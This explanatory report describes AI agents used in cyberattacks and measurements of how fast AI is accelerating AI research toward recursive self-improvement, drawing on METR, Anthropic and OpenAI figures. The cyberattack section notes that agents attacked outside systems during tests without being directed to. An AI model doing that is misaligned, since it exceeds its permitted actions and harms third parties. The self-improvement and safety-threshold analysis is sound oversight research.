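The unfixed bulk reports are evidence against the idea that defenders have kept up, at least in open-source software. Attackers could also move faster than they usually do. Mythos Preview wrote browser attacks within hours of seeing public patches, and GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases from public information. But attackers may often not need such speed. Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, so old flaws remain useful.

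Attackers have already used AI agents to exploit old flaws. In November 2026, Google's researchers reported that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack. The tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). One system wrote and launched attacks without human input, but the flaws it targeted already had patches, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). Somebody else had already found those flaws, so the system's advantage came from automating the attack.

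Whether this was the first such attack depends on the definition. In September, Gambit Security had described autonomous agents breaking into hundreds of online retailers for about $25 each. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also tracks campaigns in which autonomous agents broke into several kinds of system using standard tools. Agents have also attacked outside systems during tests, without anyone directing them to.

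TrendAI found both autonomous and assisted work in three other campaigns it analysed, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the country confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents, four of them successful, including two against critical infrastructure. Four out of five is a poor estimate of agents' success rate, since victims are more likely to investigate a break-in than a failed attempt. The term "AI-assisted" is also too broad to show how much of the work people did.

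Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to agents. Lists of exploited software flaws would miss some of these attacks. For example, The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's national cybersecurity agency warned of AI-assisted attackers who misused trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments. Attackers may not need a software flaw to do this.

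## AI research and the speed of self-improvement

Agents that can repair programs and search the Linux kernel can also do much of the programming in AI research. Better agents could then help build their successors sooner, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Its speed depends more on how much of the work still requires a person than on how fast the agents work.

### How the remaining human work sets the pace

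Suppose a researcher wants to test a new way of training a model. She chooses the idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and decides what the result means. If agents take over a share *f* of this work and do it *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law again, now with the speed of the automated part included.

| Share of work agents do (*f*) | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 50 times faster | Instant agents |
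|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |

If agents do 90% of the work at 50 times human speed and a researcher does the rest, the work gets done about 8.5 times as fast as it would without them. Even instant agents would raise that only to 10 times. If the agents kept their original speed but took over nine-tenths of the researcher's remaining work, the speed-up would be about 34 times. An assisted team could therefore be far slower than autonomous AI even if its people do only a tenth of the work.

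The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, but a researcher can judge one experiment while agents prepare the next. It also leaves out computing power. A training run that uses all of a laboratory's chips for a week takes that long whether a human or an AI wrote the code.

It also doesn't allow for changes in what people do or how well they do it. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked about value separately from speed, because people may do extra tasks that AI makes quick but that aren't worth much. A researcher who runs ten times as many experiments isn't ten times as productive if most of them weren't worth running.

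### Researchers and agents on the same problems

In 2024, METR published RE-Bench, which gave experts and AI agents the same seven research-engineering tasks. One was to speed up a program that trains a model without changing its results. Each task came with a working but poor solution, and the score measured improvement over it. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each.

With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, which METR estimated by taking the best of several shorter attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts, which helped most while the experts were still learning the problem.

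Those agents used 2024 models, and agents can now complete much longer tasks. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. This length has recently doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If experts still overtake agents on tasks like RE-Bench's, they must therefore now need well over eight hours to do so.

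Anthropic has since compared its researchers with agents on the harder problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The score was the share of the ability gap between the two models that a method closed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that two researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents later closed nearly all of it. A program could score each attempt, so the agents could try many ideas without waiting for a person to judge them.

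Agents did much worse when they had to match a new method that people had invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked agents to find an improvement as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's method, a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of the method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

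This test is harder than it looks because the agents had to match a success that researchers had chosen to publish. They may have tried other ideas that failed, and a second group of people with the same budget might also have fallen well short. Measuring the gap between people and agents would require giving the problem to a second group.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests, which also include tasks that need more judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best designs are improving. METR rated the designs of recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly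 below the bar" for models a year earlier.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people assisted by two different AI agents. Participants had eight hours to speed up a training program, much like the RE-Bench task, and METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows how much the better agent helped its users, but not whether it would have done as well without them.

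### What the laboratories measure

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

The amount of code can grow much faster than the amount of useful research. Thomas Kwa of METR considered what such growth implies if non-coding work is a strict bottleneck. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and every project needs the same mix of coding and other work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code.

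By the same reasoning, a 45-fold rise would be possible only if coding had taken up about 98% of engineers' time in 2024, which isn't credible. Either agents have also sped up engineers' other work, or engineers now produce a lot of code they once wouldn't have thought worth writing. A comment on Kwa's post describes the second possibility, in which a company tests more product ideas but finds good ones no more often than before.

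Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If those ratings were too generous, the 26% is too high, but the growth could still be real as long as the models judged both months in the same way.

OpenAI's figures are closer to a measure of autonomous AI. The company estimated how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

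| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a lot of work. If it has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task, trying it first saves time as long as checking its result takes less than about 83 minutes.

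OpenAI also reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. Popular AI (2026) warns in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* against reading this as a threefold speed-up, since the figure measures running time rather than discoveries. Running time may partly reflect how much a company is willing to spend. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers' agents cost as much as $23,000 a day.

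### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the results of AI research at Anthropic, rather than activity such as code written or agent hours, by estimating how fast the company's models were improving. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

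Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
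| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence it could not publish, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

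METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, a laboratory now moving at twice its old pace would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not have settled the question. METR took no payment for the work, but it got free use of Anthropic's models, and one of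 its team members declined a job offer from the company.

METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic had published and what it knew. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the unpublished version acknowledged that it might already be more than double, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

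The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's July models had crossed that threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than METR's confidence interval, so no one could have said for certain whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

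### Writing the code, leading the work and needing no people

These figures are often taken as evidence for three different claims.

The claim that AI writes the code is well supported, at least at Anthropic, but it leaves open who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it, so an engineer who writes no code can still be directing an assisted team.

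The evidence that AI leads the work is weaker and covers about a quarter of the work. Even if agents did that quarter instantly, and the rest went no faster than before, the formula would give a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, which is too little to explain the doubling METR found. Unless the work Claude led was unusually valuable, most of AI's contribution must have come from people working with agents on the other three-quarters.

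The evidence does not support the claim that AI needs no people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. But people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, reports Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

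AI progress could become dangerously fast without AI doing all the research. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. The report had argued mainly that Anthropic's models could not fully automate research. If AI tools made a team ten times as fast, everyone else would have far less time to prepare for its next model, even if people still chose every experiment.

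### Whether judgement remains a bottleneck

Developers have improved their models largely through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that score well. This works best when a program can do the scoring. Epoch AI found that the test results showing faster progress were mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction works, which makes it hard to use reinforcement learning to teach models to choose one. By Amdahl's law, as long as people still make that choice at their old speed, it limits how fast the whole process can go, however fast the agents become.

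The main reply is that AI's judgement is improving too. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than its researchers had at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, The Next Web reports. But the test favoured Claude if Anthropic picked those points because the researcher had gone wrong there. Choosing the next step within a project is also easier to test than deciding which project to start.

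People can also be more selective about what they review. A researcher who used to examine every result might look only at the few that agents found promising, which reduces the human share of the work without removing it. The risk is that a person may never see a good idea that the agents wrongly discarded. Engineers run the same kind of risk when they triage an agent's reports less closely.

### Whether computing power remains a bottleneck

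Researchers need chips to test their ideas, which limits how much AI can speed up research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must have sped up researchers to double the overall pace despite this limit. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

In Cotra's estimate, a model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently training uses that power. If only the efficiency improves faster, it has to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the doubling itself.

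She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important in finding such improvements:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour required keeps growing. Cotra estimates about ten times, though she considers the figure very uncertain.

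Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. That agrees with her estimate, but such reports are poor evidence. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR also found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff had too few participants and answer options that were too coarse.

If agents work 50 times as fast as people, a tenfold speed-up requires agents to do about 92% of the work researchers used to do. That is possible even though Claude led only 26% of the work in August, because researchers may have directed agents through most of the rest.

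In Cotra's model, limited computing power slows self-improvement but does not stop it. Another tenfold increase in labour, with no extra chips, would make discovery about 3.2 times faster. This result depends heavily on the assumption that more labour can partly make up for fewer experiments. If each discovery needed a fixed number of large experiments, extra labour would add nothing once all the chips were in use. Agents might get around that limit by designing smaller experiments or making existing ones run faster, as in RE-Bench.

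METR's findings somewhat support the view that computing power has not yet tightly limited progress, because Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats this as a strong reason to expect recursive self-improvement soon, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. A bottleneck may also stay hidden until the work around it speeds up. For example, code review was rarely the slowest step in software projects when people wrote all the code.

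The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario for full recursive self-improvement, computing power is the only remaining limit on the pace. A laboratory could test how close it is to that point by randomly dividing part of its computing budget between experiments chosen by its researchers and experiments chosen by AI agents. If the agents' experiments improved its models at least as much for the same computing power, the researchers' judgement would no longer be a reason to keep them involved.
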